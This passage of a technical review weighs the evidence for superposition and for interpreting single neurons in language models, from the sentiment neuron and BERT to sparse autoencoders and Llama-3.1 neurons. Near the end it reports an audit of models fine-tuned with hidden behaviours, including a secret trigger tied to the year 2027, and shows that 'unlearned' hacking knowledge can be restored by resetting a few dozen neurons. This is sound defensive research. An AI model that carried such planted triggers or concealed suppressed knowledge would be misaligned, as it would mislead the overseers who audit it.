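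Some popular evidence for superposition is less useful. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money may be responding only to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) finds that such shared word forms distort measures of superposition. Extracting thousands of interpretable features from a layer with a sparse autoencoder is also ambiguous evidence that the layer held those features in superposition. The survey by Shi and colleagues describes autoencoders that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

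### The best case for superposition

The case for superposition is strongest in language models, where useful features are numerous and rare. Elhage and colleagues give themselves as an example. Language models know about several of them, although their names probably appear less than once in a million tokens. At that frequency, two such people almost never come up at the same token, so representing them with the same units does little harm. Many features can also fit in a small space, because a space with $m$ dimensions has only $m$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $m$. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, think there is already "ample evidence" that neural networks use superposition.

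Superposition is harder to avoid in the residual stream than in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even perfectly identified features would have to pass through this narrow stream, where their directions overlap. The overlap should create interference weights, which connect features in ways that are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or harm it. To study these weights, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Anthropic's researchers had already seen many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Superposition would produce such connections, but they are weak evidence about whether individual neurons are polysemantic.

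Cammarata's results from image networks are therefore compatible with a large amount of superposition in language models, as long as most of it is in the residual stream. They are mainly evidence against concluding that a layer has too few neurons for its features just because one neuron responds to odd things.

| Test | Toy neurons with rare features | Last-layer neurons in the retrained InceptionV1 |
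|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Poor: each neuron responds to several features | Good, in Cammarata's judgement |
| Range | Poor: weak activations often come from other features | Unknown |
| Use | Good: the weights show what each neuron contributes | Unknown for most neurons |
| Basis | Fair: ReLU aligns features with small sets of neurons | Unknown: no published comparison with learned directions |
| Completeness | Poor: a feature often needs two or more neurons | Unknown |

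The toy column has firmer entries because Elhage and colleagues chose the features and could check every neuron against them.

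## Neurons in GPT-2 and other early language models

The first famous neuron in a language model tracked sentiment, unlike the mixed neurons of the toy networks. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read the text one byte (usually one character) at a time and was trained only to predict the next byte, without labels marking which reviews were favourable.

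The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognise favourable reviews from the units' values, with a penalty for relying on many units. One unit stood out, and its values on film reviews formed two separate groups, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

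The small gap in accuracy means that the best direction the classifier found across all the units was barely better than this one unit's axis. It is weaker evidence for Radford and colleagues' conclusion that the unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment, because other units could hold copies of the same information without raising the accuracy. The network also used the unit when writing reviews. When the researchers held it at 1, the reviews were favourable, and when they held it at −1, the reviews were mostly complaints, although some contained a cheerful sentence.

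Elhage and colleagues' toy model predicts that a feature gets its own unit if it is common and important. In a collection of product reviews, few features are more common or important than whether the writer liked the product. The sentiment neuron is therefore a poor guide to how a model trained on all kinds of text represents rare features.

### One BERT neuron, three labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for meaningful neurons in BERT by reading the sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of particular songs, the top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher with only one of these collections would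 have given the neuron a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a random sample or the ten sentences that most activated a neuron. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in 14% of the random ones. But the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Sets from random directions also had patterns about as often as sets from neurons, at 82%.

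The explanation is partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the activation space. Similarly, the ten people who live furthest north-east in France are probably neighbours with a lot in common, but the traits they share don't define "north-east". The same search in Spain would find ten neighbours who have different things in common.

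The result for random directions is weaker evidence against interpreting individual neurons than it seems. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neuron" for one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final hidden state. Like the residual stream, this state has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its axes to be more interpretable than random directions. The warning about top examples applies to MLP neurons too.

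### Letting GPT-4 write the labels

GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 307,200 MLP neurons, too many for people to label by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the work to GPT-4. Cammarata is the same researcher who now argues that most neurons are readable. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
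2. A second copy of GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one unrelated to the real values scores about 0.

A high score can hide a large error. Suppose a neuron responds to cities and, half as strongly, to days of the week, but GPT-4 has labelled it "names of cities":

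| | He | flew | to | Paris | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.875, although the label misses one of the neuron's two meanings.

OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Huang and colleagues give the number of neurons with high-scoring explanations as about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. In their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report an average score of only 0.147 for layer 10. Scores also fell as the model under study grew.

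Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated both steps. These directions had an average explanation score of 0.718 in layer 10. The comparison favours the directions, because the search selected them for high scores but did not select the neurons that way. A weak explainer model can also cause a low score. GPT-4's explanations were worse than human-written ones, and larger explainer models did better than smaller ones.

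Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model list words or phrases that fit each label, then put these into sentences. On average, 64% of them activated the neuron. The researchers also collected text that activated each neuron, and on average 50% of it fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia.

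Their test counted any activation above zero as a response. This lowers the purity score, since a faint response to something outside the label counts as much as a strong one. It also raises the hit rate, so the 64% is the more worrying figure, because over a third of the examples that should have activated a neuron did not activate it at all.

They also swapped activations between prompts to test whether the model used the neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. For each task, they picked the neurons whose GPT-4 explanations best matched the relevant concept, such as numbers or places. Swapping these neurons' values changed the answers about as often as swapping random neurons' values, except for numbers, where the explanations helped a little. But neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects.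 The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against GPT-4's explanations than against the neurons themselves. Still, they found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, which could mean that no neuron carries the concept or that many do.

### Phrases spread over several neurons

Gurnee and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from a feature and looking for its neurons. They used sparse probing, which trains classifiers that can use only $k$ neurons, to study more than 100 features in seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

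Some of the features were phrases such as "prime factors" and "social security", whose words mean something different apart. In the early layers, the researchers found many neurons that almost perfectly separated one of these phrases from other phrases containing either word. On a much wider sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. But when the researchers summed the activations of three such neurons, the total was higher for "social security" than for nearly everything else.

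This can work because an unrelated phrase rarely activates all three neurons. Suppose each neuron responds to "social security" and to its own random 1% of all other phrases. One neuron alone is nearly useless as a detector, because it also responds to thousands of other phrases. The chance that an unrelated phrase activates all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The scheme suits phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so the patterns for two phrases never add up to the pattern for a third, unlike those for *key* and *shoe*, which added up to the pattern for *bell*.

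Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model. It is better evidence than a list of odd inputs that activate one neuron, because it shows how a neuron's mixed responses could be useful. However, the researchers calculated the sum themselves. To answer Cammarata's objection to the car circuit in InceptionV1, someone would also have to show that a later part of the model uses those neurons to detect the phrase.

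Single neurons were easier to interpret in the middle layers. One responded to the word "return" only in programs written in Go. Another responded to French text, and without it the model was worse at predicting French but hardly changed on other languages. Switching it off raised the average error on French by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, perhaps because larger models have more neurons that serve the same function.

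A feature that takes several neurons to detect is not always in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of an athlete feature. If a model has one neuron for footballers and another for baseball players, a classifier will need several neurons to identify athletes well, even though each neuron is easy to label. Most of the athlete neurons they found turned out to respond to everything about a sport, and the supposed hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

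### Why Anthropic tried to replace neurons

By late 2023, many researchers wanted to interpret units other than neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Their group at Anthropic had first tried to train models whose neurons did not mix features, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. That rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to several things, because language models are trained to minimise prediction loss and a mixed neuron can lower it further. Suppose four contexts, A to D, are equally common and each has its own correct next word. A neuron that fires only in A leaves three possible words in the other contexts, so the average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. A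 neuron that fires in both A and B always leaves two possible words, so the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, for the same reason that a unit in the binary code carried more information than one in the local code.

Bricken and colleagues turned instead to a sparse autoencoder, which they trained on the finished model's activations. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the list of 512 activations on one token. The autoencoder calculates a strength $f_i$ for each learned feature, then rebuilds the list by adding up the features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$:

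$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, the directions and the constants $\mathbf{b}$ and $c_i$ to minimise

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, as in Olshausen and Field's model of V1. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

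If two neurons often have activations of 3 and 4 together, features aligned with the neurons would need strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single feature along the direction (0.6, 0.8) reproduces the same pattern with a strength of 5. This lowers the penalty, so training will tend to put a feature there.

Bricken and colleagues focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features, about 460 of which were never or almost never active. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. That share rose from 25% for the faintest activations to 98% for the strongest. The neuron most similar to this feature responded to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic was a small part.

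One of the researchers rated neurons and features without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of each one's activations and gave it up to 14 points for how confident, specific and consistent an explanation he could find. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he could not guess what the neuron represented.

This result did much to discredit neurons as units of analysis, but it came from one rater and one very small model. A layer of 512 neurons that has to help predict code, science and dozens of languages is close to the worst case for finding one feature per neuron. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoders in a larger model, and their results were much more favourable to neurons.

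### How the learned features have fared

One difficulty, already visible in 2023, is that the number of features an autoencoder finds depends on its size, which the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues' smallest autoencoder, with 512 features, had one for base64, a format that writes files as strings of letters and digits. Their autoencoder with 4,096 features had three: one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The one with 16,384 features had many more. This is called *feature splitting*. The finer features can be real, since the one for encoded text revealed something about the model that the researchers had not thought to look for.

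Another fault, *absorption*, follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, and both are present with strength 1 whenever a dog comes up. Two separate features incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single dog feature that points halfway between the two directions can represent both with a strength of 1.41, so its penalty is lower. This difference favors training the animal feature not to fire for dogs. Someone who reads the animal feature's examples will see cats, horses and birds, label it "animals", and not notice that dogs are missing.

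More data does not reliably solve this. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of text and matched each feature with its closest counterpart in an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one kind of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features matched closely after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The smaller runs still preserved the model's predictions nearly as well, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

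Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. The features still covered similar spaces, and those that changed between runs contributed little to the reconstruction. The instability is therefore less serious for describing the layer as a whole than for interpreting an individual feature.

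Features still have measurable advantages. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, scored how well a unit's activations separate different concepts, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). On texts about 14 topics, the average was 0.405 for the original units of Gemma-2-2B and 0.680 for the features of a large autoencoder. The researchers also tried to remove concepts. When they set a concept's most active units to zero, features did better than the original units in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When they instead reduced each activation according to how likely it was to come from that concept, features did better in 38 of 40. But the "neurons" in this study were again numbers in the hidden state, so the results do not show that features are better than MLP neurons.

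### Readable features in an untrained network

The most awkward result is that automated explanations can score about as well for untrained networks as for trained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gave Pythia models random weights and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature and tried to use it to recognise which tokens activated that feature. The scores were similar to those for trained models in many settings, especially with larger models. They fell close to chance only in a control test on the trained models, which replaced each token's input with new random numbers every time the token appeared.

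The explanations of the random networks could still be accurate. Even with random weights, a network gives the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word and little else. Features in later layers covered a wider range of words in trained models but stayed simple in random ones. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their small model and found many features for single words but few others that made sense. A label can therefore score highly because it accurately describes a pattern in the text, even if the network never learned to use that pattern.

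The same problem affects neurons. Suppose an untrained neuron with random weights responds mainly to the current word, and we run ten million tokens through the network. A word that makes up one token in 10,000 will appear about 1,000 times. If that word happens to activate the neuron most strongly, it will fill all of the top twenty examples. A reader will label the neuron after that word, and every example will fit the label. We should expect consistent top examples from almost any unit that gives similar inputs similar values, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' results with random directions also suggest.

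*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a simple classifier that was trained on the activations of a BERT with random weights and could still predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent, although that BERT had learned nothing about films or opinions. The paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights and measuring how much better the trained network does. The evidence for the sentiment neuron is stronger than any set of examples could provide, because changing the neuron's value changed what the network wrote.

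| Test | Sentiment neuron | GPT-2 XL neurons with the best GPT-4 labels | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Good for reviews, unknown for other text | Poor: a third of matching examples get no response | Mixed: often specific, but absorption leaves gaps |
| Range | Good: two separate groups of values | Poor: half of all activations do not fit the label | Fair: labels fit strong activations better than weak ones |
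| Use | Good: fixing its value changes the reviews | Poor, except partly for numbers | Good for the features that researchers have tested |
| Basis | Good: nearly as accurate as the best direction found | Poor against directions chosen for their scores | Depends on the random start and the number of features |
| Completeness | Unknown: other units may hold copies | Poor: no single neuron changed an answer | Poor: several features often cover one topic |

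Neurons have a practical advantage over learned features because everyone who studies GPT-2 XL works with the same 307,200 neurons. If GPT-4 labelled a neuron badly in 2023, a researcher with a better explainer can return to that neuron and correct the label. Two people who train autoencoders on the same model may have no features in common, which would leave them no shared labels to correct.

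## Neurons in Llama 3.1 and what they write to the output

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). OpenAI had already done this for GPT-2 XL, an older model. Two later groups studied the same Llama model with better ways of finding the neurons that matter and of reading what they add to the output. Llama's neurons work differently from the ones described so far.

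### Gates and signs

Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the list of numbers that a layer's neurons read from the residual stream. A neuron in Llama takes two weighted sums of $\mathbf{z}$, passes the first through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the results:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{z}) \, (\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{z}), \qquad \text{SiLU}(s) = \frac{s}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first sum therefore acts as a gate for the second. These are the activations for four combinations:

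| | $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{z} = 2$ | $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{z} = -2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gate open ($\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{z} = 3$) | 5.7 | −5.7 |
| Gate nearly closed ($\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{z} = -3$) | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The neuron then adds $a\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream, where $\mathbf{w}$ is a vector fixed by training. An activation of 5.7 adds $5.7\mathbf{w}$, and an activation of −5.7 subtracts the same amount. A ReLU neuron can only add its vector or do nothing, but a gated neuron can add or subtract its vector, depending on the input.

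Choi and colleagues describe a neuron whose most negative activations come from passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. Its most positive activations come from phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". The neuron seems to separate west from east by the sign of its activation, and the examples would look like a mixture of places if the sign were ignored.

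### Two labels for every neuron

Choi and colleagues therefore gave each neuron separate labels for its positive and negative activations, more than 900,000 in all. They searched a million chat conversations and a large sample of web text for the passages that activated each neuron most strongly in each direction. As in OpenAI's method, one language model described the passages and a second scored the description, but Choi and colleagues generated 25 descriptions for each label and kept the highest-scoring one.

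Trying many descriptions of a neuron makes a large difference to the score. One neuron's passages were in English, Russian and Italian. The description "mentions of stability, reliability" scored 0.08 for this neuron, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Labelling the whole model would cost around $21,000, at about 4.6 cents per neuron.

The automated labels scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for labels that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. This comparison favours the automated labels, because the program had used the same kind of score to choose the best of its 25 attempts. Labels that fit only strong activations could still score well, because 20 of the 25 passages used to score each label were among those that activated the neuron most strongly, and the other five were random. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's behaviour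 sometimes depends on weaker activations, which their labels might not describe. The labels also leave out $\mathbf{w}$, because they describe only what activates a neuron.

### How few neurons does a task need?

Arora and colleagues chose a task, subject-verb agreement, and looked for the neurons that a model needs to perform it. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should score "does" higher than "do", even though the nearest noun, "managers", is plural. If "athlete" becomes "athletes", it should score "do" higher. The score $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences from each of four templates to choose neurons, and 40 other pairs to test the choice.

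They call the chosen set of neurons a circuit. To test a circuit $C$, they fixed every other neuron at its average activation and measured $m(C)$. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons and leaving the others alone, which gives $m(\bar{C})$. Writing $m(M)$ for the untouched model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with everything fixed, their two measures are

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

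Suppose the untouched model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the model with everything fixed scores them equally. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.6 points, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model without the circuit gives a gap of 0.4 points, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness here resembles the test of completeness used in this report for single units, except that a low value is good. If other neurons could also favor the right verb, the model would still score it higher without the circuit, and completeness would stay high.

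There are too many possible circuits to test them all, so Arora and colleagues gave each neuron an attribution score and kept the top $k$. The score is the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the effect on $m$, per unit, of a small change in that activation. If a neuron goes from 1 to 3 when the subject becomes plural, and each extra unit of activation adds 0.2 to $m$, its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

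That effect is hard to estimate in a deep network because it changes as the activation changes. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages it over several values between the two activations. Arora and colleagues also used RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers when calculating the effect. They used RelP only to choose the neurons, and ran the final tests of faithfulness and completeness on the original network.

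### Before or after the second matrix

Earlier studies compared sparse autoencoder features with "neurons" taken from the MLP's output, after the second matrix had combined the activations (a step called the down projection). These neurons performed badly. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before that step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller on the same model.

For example, suppose a layer has one active neuron, with an activation of 2 and an output vector of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The second matrix turns that activation into (1, −1, 1, 1), so describing the computation one number at a time takes one number before the matrix and four after it. A layer of this model outputs 4,096 numbers, and each neuron's vector can change all of them. Measuring after the matrix therefore makes a circuit of one neuron look like a circuit of thousands of units, even though the output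 has fewer than a third as many numbers as the layer has neurons.

The numbers after the matrix, like the residual stream, have no privileged basis. The poor results for "neurons" in those studies were therefore about arbitrary axes, as they had been for BERT's hidden state. The choice of measuring point also fits Linsefors's view that models compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

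With Integrated Gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features did. With RelP, that difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's MLP neurons, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Autoencoders also have the disadvantage of reconstructing the activations imperfectly. Arora and colleagues had to include the leftover error as a separate component in the autoencoder circuits, which was unnecessary for neurons because they leave no error.

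Agreement is a favourable task for neurons because almost every English sentence needs it, so, like sentiment in product reviews, it is likely to have dedicated units. The autoencoders also came from one published set, although Arora and colleagues report supporting results for two Gemma models. A list of 200 neurons is still far from an explanation. When Arora and colleagues traced connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about a tenth of the candidate connections, or tens of thousands, to reach 80% faithfulness.

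### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To answer the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model might first find the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had found these steps in a Claude model using learned features. Arora and colleagues looked for them in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind.

For the Dallas question, their program found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. The researchers read Choi and colleagues' labels for these neurons and picked 23 that seemed meaningful. They sorted the 23 into six groups that match those in the Anthropic study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

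They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fit the groups' names. This is good evidence that the model uses those groups, but the researchers chose the multiplier for each group, and their explanation doesn't cover the 234 neurons they left out.

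Arora and colleagues also scaled the activation of a single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions. The neuron is labeled as responding negatively to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling it was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the questions, such as "Texas" instead of "Austin". Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron with such an effect in GPT-2 XL, even for naming capitals. The two studies used different models and questions, and Arora and colleagues also had a better way of choosing neurons, because they started from each neuron's estimated effect on the answer.

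The input labels explain some of these effects poorly. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un". The second label would not help someone searching for neurons that help the model output "Austin".

### Reading a neuron from its output vector

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, propose interpreting a neuron by which words it makes more likely when it is active, rather than by what activates it. Comparing $\mathbf{w}$ directly with the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token works badly for early and middle layers, because the later layers still transform whatever the neuron adds.

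They use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced in July. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, sets out the calculation. Take a small change to the residual stream $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and calculate how it changes the final residual stream $\mathbf{h}_L$ at the same token and at later ones. Average this over many texts and positions, and multiply by the output matrix $W_U$:

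$$V_\ell = W_U J_\ell, \qquad J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_L}{\partial \mathbf{h}_\ell}$$

$V_\ell$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the row for "John" by a neuron's output vector gives a score that estimates how much the neuron pushes the model towards producing "John", now or later in the text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes two ways to interpret a vector using these rows. The first ranks all the tokens by their scores. The second rebuilds the vector from as few rows as possible, which should show whether it combines several unrelated words.

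Even a meaningless vector has top-ranked tokens. If those tokens are spellings of the same word, the list can look convincing for the same reason that BERT's top sentences did. The strength of the match is better evidence. If the tokens' rows pointed in random directions, a random vector in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with its best match among about 128,000 tokens.

*J-Space* points out that the lens handles concepts longer than one token awkwardly, gives noisy readings in roughly the first third of a model, and can miss anything the model represents in a form unsuited to words. The lens is an average, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions add a lot of noise to it. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate average for each, and gives little weight to the bad ones.

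### The hacker's John and the evangelist

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 becomes active in questions about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron's effect on the output is simple, because in both cases it makes "John" more likely. The description of this neuron that Choi and colleagues' method produced does not mention the name John.

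This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds a positive multiple of $-\mathbf{w}$. Suppose $\mathbf{w}$ scores −1.1 for "John" and 0.2 for "Mary" on the J-lens. An activation of −3 then raises "John" by 3.3 and lowers "Mary" by 0.6. The top tokens of $\mathbf{w}$ itself are therefore words that the neuron hardly ever promotes.

A neuron's output is consistent partly by design, because the neuron always adds the same vector, varying only in sign and size. That vector could still represent unrelated things, for example by raising "John" and "bicycle" together. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is the most direct evidence in their study against the view that neurons combine unrelated features, but it covers only concepts that the J-lens can detect.

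The label "adds John" correctly describes what this neuron does, but it identifies a word rather than a topic. The password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist share only a name, as Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip did in one of CLIP's neurons. The neuron is in layer 28 of 32, and we should expect neurons this close to the end to promote particular words. Anyone using it to detect password cracking would also flag text from Bible study.

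### Moving neurons and removing facts

Another reason researchers gave up on neurons was that the same concept seemed to have different representations in different layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by adding a neuron's output at another layer instead of its own. The effect stayed roughly the same across most layers. This makes neurons in different layers easier to compare, because one interpretation of an output vector can hold for much of the model.

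Facts were spread across more neurons. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts, and for each of 15 they had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons before the model got it wrong. When they intervened on the neurons that helped the model recall García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it instead named Borges, another famous Latin American writer.

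Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable, because the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. How well this supports their conclusion depends on how strictly one defines "related". A neuron for novels, Colombia or Spanish surnames clearly helps to identify García Márquez, but almost any neuron for books, places or people is somewhat related to a fact about a novelist.

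### Detecting, steering and auditing

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They used a Claude agent or a simple search to choose neurons based on the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

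The two results may differ because neurons are easier to interpret by what they add to the output than by what activates them. Steering uses only a neuron's output vector, while detection depends on its inputs. One neuron may respond to several topics, which a trained classifier can tell apart by combining many neurons. Using individual neurons does have the advantage of requiring no labelled examples.

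The audit was a harder test. According to 新智元, Claude Opus 5.5 examined models that had received small amounts of extra training. In 58 of them, the training had added a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word the model would hint at but never say. Another ten were clean. The auditor did not know what any model had learned, and it examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools:

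| Auditor's tools | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the largest changes from the extra training | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

The neurons' measured contribution is the rise from 61% to 75%, not the full rise from 40% to 75% that 新智元 describes as nearly a doubling. The neurons might have supplied some of the earlier gain too if the auditor had received them first. Repeating the test with autoencoder features in place of neurons would show whether neurons in particular were responsible.

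One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. The method can work without triggering the behaviour because it compares each neuron in the retrained model with the same neuron in the original. Shone and Dunlap found that extra training mostly reuses neurons for the functions they already had, so labels from the original model still apply.

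They also examined 23 models that others had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Some of these models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first on most of the questions they could originally answer. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their original state brought back some of the suppressed answers.

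For four of the methods, training strengthened neurons that are active on all text, multiplying their activations by 3 to 50, and by hundreds for one method. These neurons strongly affect the result, but they don't represent hacking or anything else in the input. For two other methods, removing a single direction from the model's internal state raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A direction described the change in these two methods better than any single neuron would have.

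### Sparse and readable are different findings

A circuit is sparse if a small number of units accounts for a behaviour, and a unit is readable if a short description predicts what activates it or what it does. A code with fewer units can be harder to read, as it was for the cup, the key and the other six objects.

Arora and colleagues' agreement test therefore shows that neurons give circuits as small as autoencoder features do, but it doesn't show which are easier to describe. The capital question comes closer to testing readability, because the labels predicted most of the effects, but it covered only 23 neurons, which people had selected for their labels. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to group them. Tigges and colleagues also report sparsity and ease of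 description as separate findings.

Sparsity can also mean either a small share of neurons or a small number of them. inneratom-ai finds that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. The number matters more to a person interpreting the neurons, who has more of them to read in a larger model.

Shone and Dunlap's results concern readability, and the two kinds of label do differently on the five tests:

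| Test | Labels for what activates a neuron | Labels for what a neuron adds |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Fair: good on the strongest passages, but one neuron can respond to unrelated topics | Good: two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer |
| Range | Largely untested: most scoring passages are strong ones | Good, once the sign is known |
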